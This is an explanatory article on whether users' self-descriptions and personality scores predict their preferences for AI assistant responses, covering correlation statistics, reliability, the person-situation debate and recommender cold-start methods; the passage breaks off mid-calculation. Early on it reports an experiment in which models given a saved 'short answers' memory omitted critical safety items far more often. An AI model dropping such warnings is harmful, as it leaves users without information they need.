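# Do people's self-descriptions predict what they want from an AI assistant?

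## What counts as a self-description, and how its predictive value is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can adapt their responses to what users say about themselves. Users answer sign-up questions, move sliders, save instructions and pick a tone from a menu. In research studies, they also fill in personality questionnaires. Designers need these answers most at the *cold start*, when a system has no behavioural data about a new user. Researchers have to measure how well the answers predict which responses the same people later prefer, and those measurements can mislead.

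Suppose a user called Ruth ticks "concise" when she signs up for an AI assistant. Over the next few weeks, the assistant sometimes shows her two answers to the same question and asks which is better. She picks the longer one seven times out of ten. What should the designers conclude?

Ruth may misjudge her own taste, but other explanations fit just as well. She may like longer answers for the same reason other people do, because they contain more of what anyone needs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 rated responses and found that, among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. Ruth may also have meant "concise" as free of padding, or been thinking of quick questions on her phone. Her choosing the longer answer seven times out of ten is also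 weak evidence, since coin tosses would produce at least that many longer choices about 17% of the time.

Taking a ticked preference at face value can also make advice worse. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday decisions to advise on, with and without the line "Prefers short, simple answers" in the assistant's memory. The saved line raised the share of answers that left out a critical item for every model, from 4% to 12% for one of the least affected and from 16% to 64% for the most affected. Short answers could still include the critical item. On a question about where to put a generator, the worst-affected model once kept the safety warning in a 23-word answer.

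Comparing people like Ruth with people who did not tick the box would show whether the tick helps predict this choice. If those who did not tick it pick the longer answer 85% of the time and people like Ruth pick it 70% of the time, the tick helps, even though both groups usually pick the longer answer. If both groups pick it 70% of the time, the tick does not help, even if Ruth meant it sincerely.

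### From personality to settings

A self-description is anything a person says about themselves or their preferences when they are not judging a particular response. The most general kind is *trait self-report*, or answers to a questionnaire about one's general personality. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) measured participants' extroversion with the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard questionnaire, then had them talk with an assistant randomly made extroverted or introverted. A measure of extroversion isn't about assistants, so using it to predict what someone wants from an assistant requires a guess, such as that outgoing people like outgoing software.

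People's opinions and values matter in some conversations, such as a discussion of immigration, and hardly at all in others, such as a request for a spreadsheet formula. The richest public record of this kind of self-description is PRISM, which covers 1,500 people in 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that before talking to any model, participants wrote down their personal values and guiding principles, plus a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended responses from PRISM. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values each came up in fewer than a quarter. People also often separated what an AI should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested", a distinction that a slider cannot record.

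Sliders record *stated priorities*, which are ratings of how much a general attribute of responses matters to a person. PRISM participants rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that a model produces "factual and informative responses", and rated other attributes, such as safety and creativity, the same way. People can interpret the same attribute differently, so two people who both rate factuality at 90 can disagree about which of two responses is more factual.

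A *concrete request*, such as "shorter answers", leaves much less to interpret because it concerns a property of responses that anyone can observe, in this case by counting words. Chen and colleagues found requests like this in the comments that PRISM participants wrote after their conversations. Such a comment is partly a reaction to the responses the participant has just seen, so it counts as a self-description only when it is used to predict judgements in other conversations.

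Settings and saved instructions can hold any of these things, from "I'm an anxious person" to "no bullet points". The user writes them once, and the product keeps applying them, even to questions the user did not have in mind at the time. This caused the missing warnings in Cahyono's experiment. A user's *profile* is the text or data about that user that a system gives a model to tailor or predict responses.

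Descriptions further down this scale are more specific and closer to the response, but they cover less. For example, Ruth's wish for short answers doesn't help decide whether the assistant should make jokes.

### The outcomes

Most experiments ask people to choose between two responses or rate each one. A preference that researchers infer from these choices or ratings is called a *revealed preference*. How generous a rater is affects their ratings, but not their choices between two responses to the same question.

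Satisfaction after a whole conversation is a broader outcome. In the experiment on extroverted and introverted assistants, participants rated their satisfaction after the discussion, along with the assistant's competence, trustworthiness, warmth and persuasiveness. Continued use is broader still. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) draws on hundreds of thousands of chatbot conversations to examine how engagement, votes and thumbs-up marks depend on response time and on whether the text appears gradually. Users' behaviour towards an assistant can therefore reflect factors that their self-descriptions do not cover.

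The last outcome is what a person endorses on reflection. Ruth might look back over a month of long answers and wish she had received short ones. It is disputed whether that judgment or her choices better show what she wants. A study that claims a self-description "predicts preferences" therefore needs to name the outcome it measured, because the same description may predict one outcome well and another poorly.

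### What a correlation looks like

Researchers often report the link between a description and an outcome as a *correlation*, written r, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together across people. A correlation is easier to picture if you divide people at the median of each measure, the point with half the people on each side, and count how many fall on the same side for both measures.

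For two normally distributed measures there is an exact answer. MathWorld's *Bivariate Normal Distribution* gives the probability that a person is above the middle on both as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), with the angle in radians. The probability of being below on both is the same, so the two together come to:

share on the same side of both medians = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With no correlation, the share is 50%. It rises to about 53% at r = 0.1, 60% at r = 0.3 and 67% at r = 0.5. So if extroversion correlates at 0.3 with enjoying a chatty assistant, then of 100 people in the more extroverted half, about 60 enjoy it more than the median person does and 40 enjoy it less. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe another reading of the same quantity, which Dunlap proposed in 1994: the chance that two people picked at random come in the same order on both measures.

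These odds are modest, but they can add up. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues that a reliably estimated correlation of .05, though very small for explaining single events, may have real consequences in the "not-very-long run". A company with millions of users might well profit from such a small edge. For an individual user like Ruth, however, a wrong guess from her questionnaire is wrong every time she opens the app, so the errors never average out.

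A low correlation can also come from poor measurement. *Reliability* is how far a measure gives the same result for the same person when repeated, and a standard formula relates it to what researchers observe:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the behavioural measure has one of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 between them shows up as 0.32. Behavioural measures can be far less reliable. Chen and colleagues randomly split each PRISM participant's conversations in half and estimated from each half how much the person's ratings depended on features such as length. The two estimates correlated at 0.02 on average. Their simulations showed that a correlation this low is to be expected with a median of six conversations per person, even if people differ stably in what they reward. A questionnaire's failure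 to predict such an unreliable estimate is therefore weak evidence that it lacks predictive value.

### Predicting satisfaction without learning what to change

A solid correlation between self-descriptions and ratings may still be useless for adapting an assistant. Suppose extroverts and introverts rate two assistants, one reserved and one chatty, on a five-point scale. If introverts simply rate both assistants half a point lower, the two groups agree about which is better, so knowing someone's group doesn't help choose an assistant for them. It would help if the groups differed by the same half point on average but also disagreed about which assistant is better.

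| | Reserved assistant | Chatty assistant | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, extroverts | 4.2 | 3.8 | Reserved |
| World A, introverts | 3.7 | 3.3 | Reserved |
| World B, extroverts | 3.8 | 4.2 | Chatty |
| World B, introverts | 3.7 | 3.3 | Reserved |

In world A, the trait predicts satisfaction, with a correlation of about 0.24 if the groups are equal in size and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. But knowing everyone's personality doesn't change the designer's choice, which is to give everyone the reserved assistant. In world B, giving everyone the same assistant produces an average rating of 3.75, whichever assistant it is, and matching people to assistants by personality raises the average to 3.95. The gain comes from a *person-by-behaviour interaction*, a difference between people in which assistant behaviour they prefer, rather than in how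 satisfied they are overall.

The interaction also has to be big enough to change which option is best for someone. If extroverts liked the reserved assistant better by 0.1 and introverts by 0.4, the strength of their preferences would differ, but the reserved assistant would still suit both groups better. Similarly, Ruth's tick could fail to change which answer is best for her when the only options are one short and one long answer. It might matter more if the assistant could choose among many lengths and give her a slightly shorter answer.

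Nobody can yet estimate precisely from assistant ratings how much of the difference between people is useful to an assistant, but survey research offers a comparison. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a dataset in which the same people answered the same questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. Of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer to each question, 61.2% was stable between occasions and 38.8% was noise. Question-specific differences made up 54.8 percentage points of the stable part, and a general tendency to answer high or low made up the other 6.4. A language model's predictions from detailed personal profiles recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. If reactions to assistants are similar, an assistant has plenty to adapt to, but a broad description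 of the person may not capture it.

### The baseline and the ceiling

For choices, the usual score is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of response pairs in which a method correctly predicts which one the person preferred. Guessing gives 50%, but a personalised method has to beat a *pooled baseline*, a prediction made from everyone's preferences together with no information about the individual. Chen and colleagues built a pooled baseline for PRISM that predicted the preferred response in 65.8% of pairs. A personalised method that scored 66% there would be only 0.2 percentage points better than a prediction based on what people in general like.

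Studies that skip this step can greatly overstate how well personal profiles predict. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed predictions from four datasets, and in every one the average answer of the other participants scored higher than the language model with its personal profiles. The choice of score also matters. When Chen and colleagues added weights fitted to each person's ratings in their other conversations, the error in predicted ratings fell, but the predicted ordering of responses did not detectably improve. An assistant needs that ordering to pick one response over another.

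Another check is to swap people's profiles. If a stranger's profile predicts Ruth's choices as well as her own does, hers contains nothing useful about her. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to scoring rules fitted to people's past choices, but the same reasoning applies to self-descriptions. On PRISM and on Community Alignment, another large preference dataset, a person's own rule predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen person's rule did. On artificial data with individual tastes built in, a person's own rule did better by 40 percentage points, so the method could detect strong individual differences. It could still have missed weaker differences or ones of a different form. Predictions also have to be scored on choices that were not used to fit the model. An older method in the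 same comparison scored 99.5% on the choices used to fit it and 61% on new ones.

Predictive accuracy has a ceiling because people do not always make the same choice twice, and no predictor can foresee a random change of mind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better.

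If people repeat their own judgements 68% of the time, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach would lie between 68% and 80%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. Suppose that each judgement matches a person's steady preference with probability p, independently on each occasion. Two judgements then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so a perfect predictor of the steady preference would be right 80% of the time. If instead people always judge some pairs the same way and choose at random on the rest, the best possible score is 68%. This range is very uncertain because the 68% comes from only ten people. If the same range applied to PRISM, personal information could add about 2 to 14 points to the pooled baseline. PRISM's pairs came from different models and often received very different ratings, so people may well judge them more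 consistently.

Researchers without repeated judgements sometimes use looser evidence of inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), about the common method of training models on human feedback, counts an inconsistency when one rater scores two similar prompt-and-response pairs at least 15 points apart. But the pairs are not identical, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

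Not every reversal is random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 people who judged moral scenarios over at least three sessions. Their answers were less stable on scenarios they found difficult, and somewhat less stable when they took longer to decide. Some people who changed their answers may still have been making up their minds. If so, the ceiling on predictive accuracy depends on which questions researchers ask.

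## How well personality questionnaires predict behaviour in general

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) began a dispute among psychologists, lasting about two decades, over how well personality questionnaires predict behaviour. Mischel reviewed studies that compared trait scores with something other than another questionnaire, and found correlations between 0.20 and 0.30 for almost any trait and behaviour. He called this the "personality coefficient", in a passage quoted in *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009). The psychologist Richard Nisbett later raised the supposed upper limit to 0.40.

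Older evidence also suggested that behaviour itself is inconsistent. In the 1920s Theodore Newcomb studied daily records of boys at a summer camp, including how much of the time each one talked at meals. Boys who were outgoing in one situation were only slightly more likely to be outgoing in others, with an average correlation across situations of about 0.14. Mischel recalls in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

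Many psychologists concluded that situations drive behaviour and that traits hardly matter. If they were right, an assistant would learn almost nothing by asking Ruth how outgoing she is.

### What averaging does

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are the wrong thing to predict. What someone does on one occasion depends on who they are with, the time of day, how they slept and much else unrelated to personality. Most of these influences cancel out over many occasions. Epstein found that people's average behaviour over 14 days predicted their average over the next 14 with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.90, according to Funder and Ozer's *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) saw the same pattern in reports that 42 people made on 3,512 randomly sampled occasions, with people's average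 levels very consistent even though their single responses seldom were.

If every occasion has the same link to the trait, and any two occasions correlate equally, the gain from averaging follows a formula:

validity over k occasions = single-occasion validity × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × consistency between occasions))

Validity here is the correlation between the questionnaire and the behaviour. Consistency is the correlation between people's behaviour on one occasion and on another. The derivation of the formula puts the questionnaire and each occasion on a scale with a standard deviation of one, then adds up k occasions. The questionnaire's covariance with the total is k times the single-occasion validity. The total's variance is k + k(k − 1) × consistency, because every pair of occasions contributes its correlation twice. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the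 formula.

Suppose the validity for one occasion is 0.15 and the consistency is also 0.15, close to Newcomb's figure. Over 20 occasions, the validity rises by a factor of √(20/3.85), or about 2.28, to about 0.34.

| Occasions averaged | Questionnaire predicting the average | Past average predicting an equally long future average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
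| 100 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Epstein's result belongs in the last column because he predicted behaviour from earlier behaviour. Averaging over occasions improves prediction from questionnaires less. However many occasions are averaged, a questionnaire's validity can't exceed the single-occasion validity divided by the square root of the consistency. That limit is 0.39 here.

The ceiling is much higher in baseball. Robert Abelson calculated in 1985 that a major-league player's batting skill correlates at only 0.056 with success in a single at-bat. A player gets about 550 at-bats in a season. If at-bats have only skill in common, the correlation between any two is 0.056 squared, or about 0.003, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.80 between skill and success over the season. More seasons would push it towards 1, because the predictor is batting skill itself. An extroversion score doesn't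 measure how much someone likes chatty software, so its correlation with that liking would level off at a much lower value.

A trait can therefore predict what someone enjoys over a year of use moderately well, but predict their reaction to the next reply only weakly. With the numbers above, if you split people at the median on extroversion and on enjoyment of chatty replies, about 55% fall on the same side of both when enjoyment is measured for a single reply, and about 63% when it is measured over a very long run of replies. The 63% figure is relevant to choosing a setting that Ruth will leave alone all year, and the 55% figure to deciding how to answer her next question.

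With these assumed numbers, a person's behaviour on one occasion predicts their behaviour on the next exactly as well as the questionnaire does, with a correlation of 0.15. The average of 20 past occasions predicts the next with a correlation of 0.34. The questionnaire's advantage would then be mainly that it is available on the first day. Real numbers will differ, and an assistant often can't tell whether someone enjoyed a reply.

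Later research measured how consistently people behave from moment to moment. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes studies in which participants rated how they were acting several times a day, for instance on a seven-point scale of extroversion. A typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour varied from person to person. Yet people's averages for one week correlated with their averages for another at about 0.9.

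The formula reconciles these findings. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that 18% to 33% of the variance in such momentary reports comes from differences between people, so reports from two random moments should correlate at 0.18 to 0.33. If people report five times a day, their averages for two different weeks should correlate at 0.88 to 0.95.

Averaging behaviour over time doesn't fully answer Mischel's objection. People may look stable because they meet much the same situations every week, which doesn't show that they would behave the same way in different ones. Someone who mostly asks an assistant about code might prefer terse answers for months, then want something quite different when they need help writing to a grieving friend.

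### Whether 0.4 is small

David Funder and Daniel Ozer took another line in 1983. Even if 0.40 was the ceiling for traits, they asked how large the effects of situations were. They went back to famous experiments that everyone accepted as proof of the situation's power and converted the results into correlations. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by Funder, lists them:

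| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Attitude change | 0.36 |
| Being in a hurry | Helping someone | 0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping someone | 0.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obeying orders to hurt them | 0.42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obeying orders to hurt someone | 0.36 |

These were classic studies, so their effects were probably larger than usual. A later review of social psychology found an average effect of 0.21, and so did a smaller survey of personality research. Funder and Ozer think both averages are too high because journals prefer to publish significant results.

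The comparison undermines the claim that situations affect behaviour far more than traits do. It doesn't show which matters more, though, because experimenters choose how different to make their situations, and a more extreme contrast would usually have produced a larger correlation.

Funder and Ozer also object to squaring correlations, which made Mischel's 0.30 sound like "less than 10 percent" of what there was to explain. They borrow an example from the statistician Richard Darlington, in which someone tosses a five-cent coin and a ten-cent coin and keeps each one that lands heads. The payoff correlates at 0.447 with the five-cent toss and at 0.894 with the ten-cent toss, so the second correlation is twice the first, just as the second coin is worth twice as much. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which misleadingly suggests that the ten-cent coin matters four times as much.

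Funder's chapter equates a correlation of 0.40 with predicting correctly 70% of the time. This assumes that the prediction and the outcome each have two equally common categories. For continuous scores split at the median, the figure is about 63%.

### Life outcomes, replications and purchases

The best evidence that traits are predictive comes from outcomes that build up over years. *The Power of Personality* (Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues, 2007) compared traits with socioeconomic status and cognitive ability as predictors of death, divorce and occupational attainment, using only studies that measured people first and then followed them. Traits predicted these outcomes about as well as socioeconomic status and cognitive ability did. None of the predictors was strong by the standards of Mischel's dispute. Their correlations with mortality were mainly below 0.10 and reached 0.24 at most.

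These links also replicate well by psychology's standards. Christopher Soto (2019), in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, tried to reproduce 78 published associations, with the analyses fixed in advance and a median of about 1,500 participants. He found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in 87% of the attempts, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. But Soto mostly relied on people's own reports of their outcomes, while Mischel's ceiling concerned outcomes measured without a questionnaire.

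Funder makes a similar complaint about his own field. He writes that many studies of the "behavioural correlates" of personality actually correlate one questionnaire with another. Even research on momentary behaviour has this problem. *How Stable, Really?* summarises a set of studies by William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher in which trait scores predicted people's overall levels of the matching behaviour. But the participants rated that behaviour themselves, using adjectives to describe how they had acted in the previous half hour, so someone who likes to think of herself as outgoing can describe herself that way on both questionnaires.

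Automatically collected records avoid this problem, and their correlations with personality scores tend to be smaller. In a study that Funder and Ozer cite, Sara Weston and colleagues matched the personality scores of more than 2,000 people to 2 million of their financial transactions. Extroversion had a correlation of only 0.09 with spending on holiday shopping.

Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) in personality and social psychology. The average was 0.19, and only a quarter were above 0.29. The collection covers situations as well as traits, and questionnaire answers as well as behaviour, so the average doesn't estimate how well traits predict observed behaviour. Still, compared with these figures, a correlation of 0.4 between a personality questionnaire and a reaction to an assistant would be surprisingly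 high, which is a reason to check the sample size.

### Matching the question to the behaviour

Some of the weakness comes from asking questions that are more general than the behaviour they are meant to predict. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977) that a self-report predicts behaviour best when the two match in specificity, which they called correspondence and later compatibility. They described any behaviour by four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. "I like technology" gives only a rough target, while "I want short answers from this assistant when I ask about code at work" specifies nearly all four.

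Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard tested the idea in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude-Behavior Relation* (1979). They asked women about their attitudes to birth control at four levels of detail, and checked two years later whether the women had used birth control pills.

| Attitude measured | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Towards birth control | 0.08 |
| Towards birth control pills | 0.32 |
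| Towards using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Towards using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

The women and the behaviour were the same in every row, so neither can explain why the correlation rose. Most of the rise, from 0.08 to 0.53, came from naming the method and then asking about using it rather than about the method itself. Specifying the two years added only 0.04. A designer with room for one extra phrase in a sign-up question should probably use it to specify what the assistant will do ("How do you feel about being given short answers?") rather than when.

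The principle also explains why broad traits predicted behaviour better in Epstein's kind of study than in Mischel's. "I am outgoing" describes a general way of behaving, so the matching outcome is a person's average behaviour across many situations. Using it to predict a single conversation is a mismatch, like using a general attitude to birth control to predict use of the pill.

Funder grants that more specific questions will predict better, almost by definition, as they get closer to the behaviour, but he doubts that they explain much. Saying that someone dominates business meetings because she has a tendency to dominate business meetings explains nothing. Calling her extroverted is riskier and more interesting, since it also implies that she will like her music loud.

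Circularity is no great problem for an assistant's designers, because the assistant doesn't need to explain Ruth's behaviour. A bigger problem is how few questions they can ask her. Covering ten features of a response across ten kinds of task would take a hundred questions, and few people will answer that many at sign-up. A personality questionnaire is attractive because one score might help predict what a person wants in all hundred cases. The evidence so far suggests that it would help only a little in each, and it would take experiments with assistants to find out whether even that much holds for them.

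### Questionnaires and laboratory tasks

Instead of asking people about themselves, psychologists can watch them do one of many tasks under controlled conditions. People's scores on these tasks are often almost unrelated to their self-descriptions.

*Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life* compared five laboratory measures of executive function, the mental skills for controlling attention and impulses, with five self-report scales that should reflect the same skills. For three of the scales, every correlation with a laboratory measure was below 0.09 in size. The self-report scales mostly correlated well with each other, at up to 0.78. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* found no correlation between how much thrill-seeking people reported and how much they showed on a simulated height in virtual reality.

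Junhua Dang, Kevin King and Michael Inzlicht argued in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (2020) that much of the weak correlation is due to the behavioural tasks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know themselves. Experimenters designed the tasks to produce the same effect in nearly everyone. In the stop-signal task, for instance, people respond quickly to a cue but must hold back when they get a stop signal. A version in which everybody slows down by a similar amount works well as an experiment because the effect shows up every time, but it ranks people poorly because they differ so little. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox.

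A task's low reliability lowers its correlation with any questionnaire. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) found that scores on the stop-signal task were largely unrelated to questionnaires. It cites a large preregistered study of impulsivity in which the behavioural measures were less repeatable than the self-reports.

Better tasks wouldn't remove the whole gap, because the two methods also call on different processes. *Same same, but different* summarises the argument that a task records performance, such as a reaction time, while a questionnaire asks people to reflect on their performance. The two can also differ in specificity, as Ajzen and Fishbein pointed out. Self-control researchers add that a task shows how well people can do when they try their hardest, while a questionnaire asks what they are usually like. Someone may be able to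 resist a distraction for ten minutes in a laboratory and still check her phone all day at home.

A session in which people choose between AI responses shares some of these problems. It is short, and if the researcher picks prompts for which most people prefer the same response, there will be few differences to predict. But choosing a response depends on taste rather than maximum effort, so the difference between people's best and usual performance matters less. Repeating the session with the same people would show how much the session itself contributes to a weak correlation.

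### When other people know better

Self-reports can still be inaccurate even if the tasks are weak, and one way to check them is to ask someone else. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire proposed a model in which people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, because others can only guess at their feelings. She expected others to be more accurate about traits that are flattering to have, such as intelligence or creativity, because vanity and self-protection distort self-ratings of those traits most.

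Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of them from friends and from strangers who had just met them. The participants then took behavioural tests, which were used to check the ratings. Participants' own ratings were the most accurate for neuroticism, while their friends' ratings were the most accurate for traits related to intellect. All three groups were about equally accurate for extroversion, which is easy to see and not especially flattering.

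*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (2022) also found that researchers had underestimated teachers' reports. Researchers had predicted that the reports would be the worst of the available measures, but the reports had the highest correlations with students' behaviour and school outcomes. The behavioural task did worse than the questionnaires. All the students attended low-income schools in France, so teachers' reports may not predict as well elsewhere.

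If Vazire's model carries over to assistants, users' descriptions of their feelings should be more trustworthy than their flattering claims about their abilities. A user who says "I get anxious when an answer is full of warnings" is describing a feeling that an observer could easily miss. If she says "I'm an expert, so skip the basics", her colleagues might be better placed to judge her expertise, but she may want the basics left out even if she is wrong about it.

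People who rate themselves higher on a flattering trait can even do worse when tested on it. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) asked people how well they keep track of their own thinking, then tested them on reasoning puzzles and a perceptual task. The questionnaire was reliable by the usual standard, since answers to its eight items agreed well with each other. Yet people who rated themselves higher tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, although another way of scoring the tests showed no link. If an assistant drops its caveats because a user has written "I always notice when I'm wrong", that user could need them more than most people do.

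## Sign-up questionnaires in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, had the cold-start problem long before AI assistants did. People who answer a recommender's sign-up questionnaire later rate films or click "like", so designers can measure how much the questionnaire helps and how quickly the benefit shrinks as ratings come in.

Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Suppose Ruth joins a film site, which has to predict her rating of *Alien* from the ratings of two existing users. Amir gave it five stars and Beth gave it two. If all three have filled in a personality questionnaire, the site can make a prediction in two steps:

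1. Correlate Ruth's trait scores with Amir's and with Beth's. Say the results are 0.8 and 0.2.
2. Average their ratings, using those similarities as weights: (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 4.4 stars.

Once Ruth has rated a dozen films, the site can judge similarity by comparing her ratings, rather than her personality, with Amir's and Beth's. If she agrees mostly with Beth, with similarities of 0.1 for Amir and 0.9 for Beth, the same arithmetic gives a lower prediction of 2.3 stars. Real systems use many more neighbours and usually correct for how generously each one rates.

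### Choosing what to ask

Before a new user has rated anything, a site can ask for their age and gender, personality, favourite genres or opinions of particular films. Age and gender are the quickest to ask about but probably the weakest predictors of taste. Fernández-Tobías, Braunhofer and colleagues (2016), in *Alleviating the New User Problem in Collaborative Filtering by Exploiting Personality Information*, cite earlier work in which personality scores improved recommendations more than demographics did. A site can also reuse one personality questionnaire for films, books and music.

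Favourite genres are closer to the behaviour being predicted, but any one comedy fan dislikes many comedies. A written description can be more exact. For *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) asked people to write at least 150 characters about the films they liked, name five of them, and then rate 40 films. A language model given only the written descriptions recommended films about as well as established methods given the named films. The comparison used different methods for the two kinds of evidence, so the similar results don't show that a description and five titles contain equal amounts of information.

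If the site asks about particular films, it has to choose them carefully. Rashid, Albert and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to Know You*, point out that a food recommender gains little by asking whether someone likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do. A travel recommender gains little by asking about Burkina Faso, because few people have been there. Similarly, an AI assistant would gain little by asking "Do you want accurate answers?", because most people would say yes.

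A sign-up questionnaire can avoid films that nearly everyone likes by asking about films that divide people. Rashid's team measured disagreement with entropy, which adds up −p × log₂(p) over the five possible ratings, where p is the share of raters who gave each one. A film that everyone rates at four stars has an entropy of zero, and a film with equal shares of all five ratings has the maximum of 2.32 bits. Choosing films by entropy alone was unusable in a pilot on the MovieLens film site, because two people each had to look through several hundred films before they found ten they could rate.

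The researchers then tried more practical methods on 351 people who joined MovieLens over ten days. Each new user saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten.

| How the site chose the films | Average pages before finishing | People who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 1.9 | 10 of 91 |
| Often seen by people who saw the films already rated | 2.3 | 10 of 92 |
| Balance of popularity and disagreement | 4.0 | 13 of 92 |
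| Mostly random | 7.0 | 16 of 76 |

The people in the last group had declined to take part in the experiment, so they may have been less patient to begin with.

Getting more ratings didn't always improve the predictions. In a simulation with the records of 7,335 heavy users, Rashid and colleagues found that the second method collected 57 ratings per person and random selection collected eight, but both led to about the same average error in predicted ratings. This is probably because the second method showed a *Star Trek* fan one *Star Trek* film after another. An assistant that asked Ruth to compare ten pairs of answers differing only in length would have the same problem, because her choices wouldn't show whether she likes jokes.

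*Adaptive Bootstrapping of Recommender Systems Using Decision Trees* (Golbandi, Koren and Lempel, 2011) describes a questionnaire in which each question depends on the previous answers. For each film it might ask about, the algorithm splits existing users into those who liked it, those who disliked it and those who don't know it. It then predicts each user's ratings from their group's averages and adds up the squared errors. The film with the smallest total becomes the first question, and the algorithm repeats the procedure within each group to choose the next ones. After a few questions, a new user is placed in a small group of existing users who gave the same answers, and that group's average ratings become the predictions for her.

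Small groups have unreliable averages, so the algorithm pulls each one towards the average of the larger group it came from:

prediction = (sum of the group's ratings + 200 × larger group's prediction) / (number of ratings + 200)

If 50 people in the group rated a film at 4.5 on average and the larger group's prediction of 3.5 has a weight of 200, the new prediction is only 3.7. That weight comes from De Pessemier, Willems and Martens (2025), in *Active learning algorithm for alleviating the user cold start problem*, who built a simpler tree with two branches per question and passed the answers on to ordinary recommenders. The interview improved recommendations on stored data, provided that users could rate most of the films. A trial with 50 real users did not show an improvement. The researchers attribute this to the users not knowing many of the items, although a trial of that size could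 also have missed a modest gain.

### When the personality quiz stops helping

Rong Hu and Pearl Pu did some of the early work on personality-based recommendation, which they tested on music. They treated people as similar if their Big Five scores correlated, as in the first calculation for Ruth, and combined this measure with similarity in ratings. The combination beat ratings alone, even for people who had already rated two, five or ten items. But the dataset had only 111 users.

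Fernández-Tobías and colleagues ran a much larger test with data from myPersonality, a Facebook application that gave people personality questionnaires and, with their permission, recorded their likes. The data covered 159,551 people and about five million likes for films, books and music. The researchers selected people with at least 20 likes in a domain, hid the likes of a fifth of these people at a time, and then revealed those likes one by one to see how the predictions changed.

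Their model gives every item a list of numbers that represent its hidden characteristics, and every user a matching list of tastes. It predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying each number in one list by its partner in the other and adding up the results. A new user has no likes from which to estimate her list, so the model builds one from her personality. It rounds each of her five trait scores to a whole number from 1 to 5, and each rounded score has its own list, estimated from existing users. The full prediction is:

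predicted liking = item's list · (list from the user's likes + sum of the lists for her five trait scores)

The dot stands for the multiplying and adding. For someone with no likes, only the personality part remains.

The researchers scored each method by mean average precision, which is higher when items the person liked appear near the top of the recommendations. For people with no likes, recommendations based on personality scored 6% to 94% higher than recommending the most popular items, depending on the domain. They did best in music, and the gain in books was 64%. The percentages are large but the scores were very small, because each method had to pick ten items out of thousands.

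Once users had a single like, the advantage disappeared, and through ten likes the model with personality scores did no better in any domain than the same model without them. The film and music tests had tens of thousands of users, so any gain of practical size should have been visible. Hu and Pu may have found a longer-lasting benefit because their sample was small, because they used ratings instead of likes, or because their method made weaker use of the ratings. Each Facebook user had answered at least 20 questionnaire items, so clicking "like" once would have been a much better use of their time for getting film recommendations.

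Likes in another domain were more useful. Fernández-Tobías and colleagues report that precision for films roughly doubled when the model also had people's music likes, and this benefit continued as people added film likes.

### How many choices a questionnaire is worth

A short calculation shows why a questionnaire's advantage can disappear so fast. Suppose people differ in how much they prefer short answers, and their true preferences have a variance of 1. Each choice a person makes reflects that preference plus random noise with a variance of L. If L is 9, two choices by the same person correlate at only 0.1.

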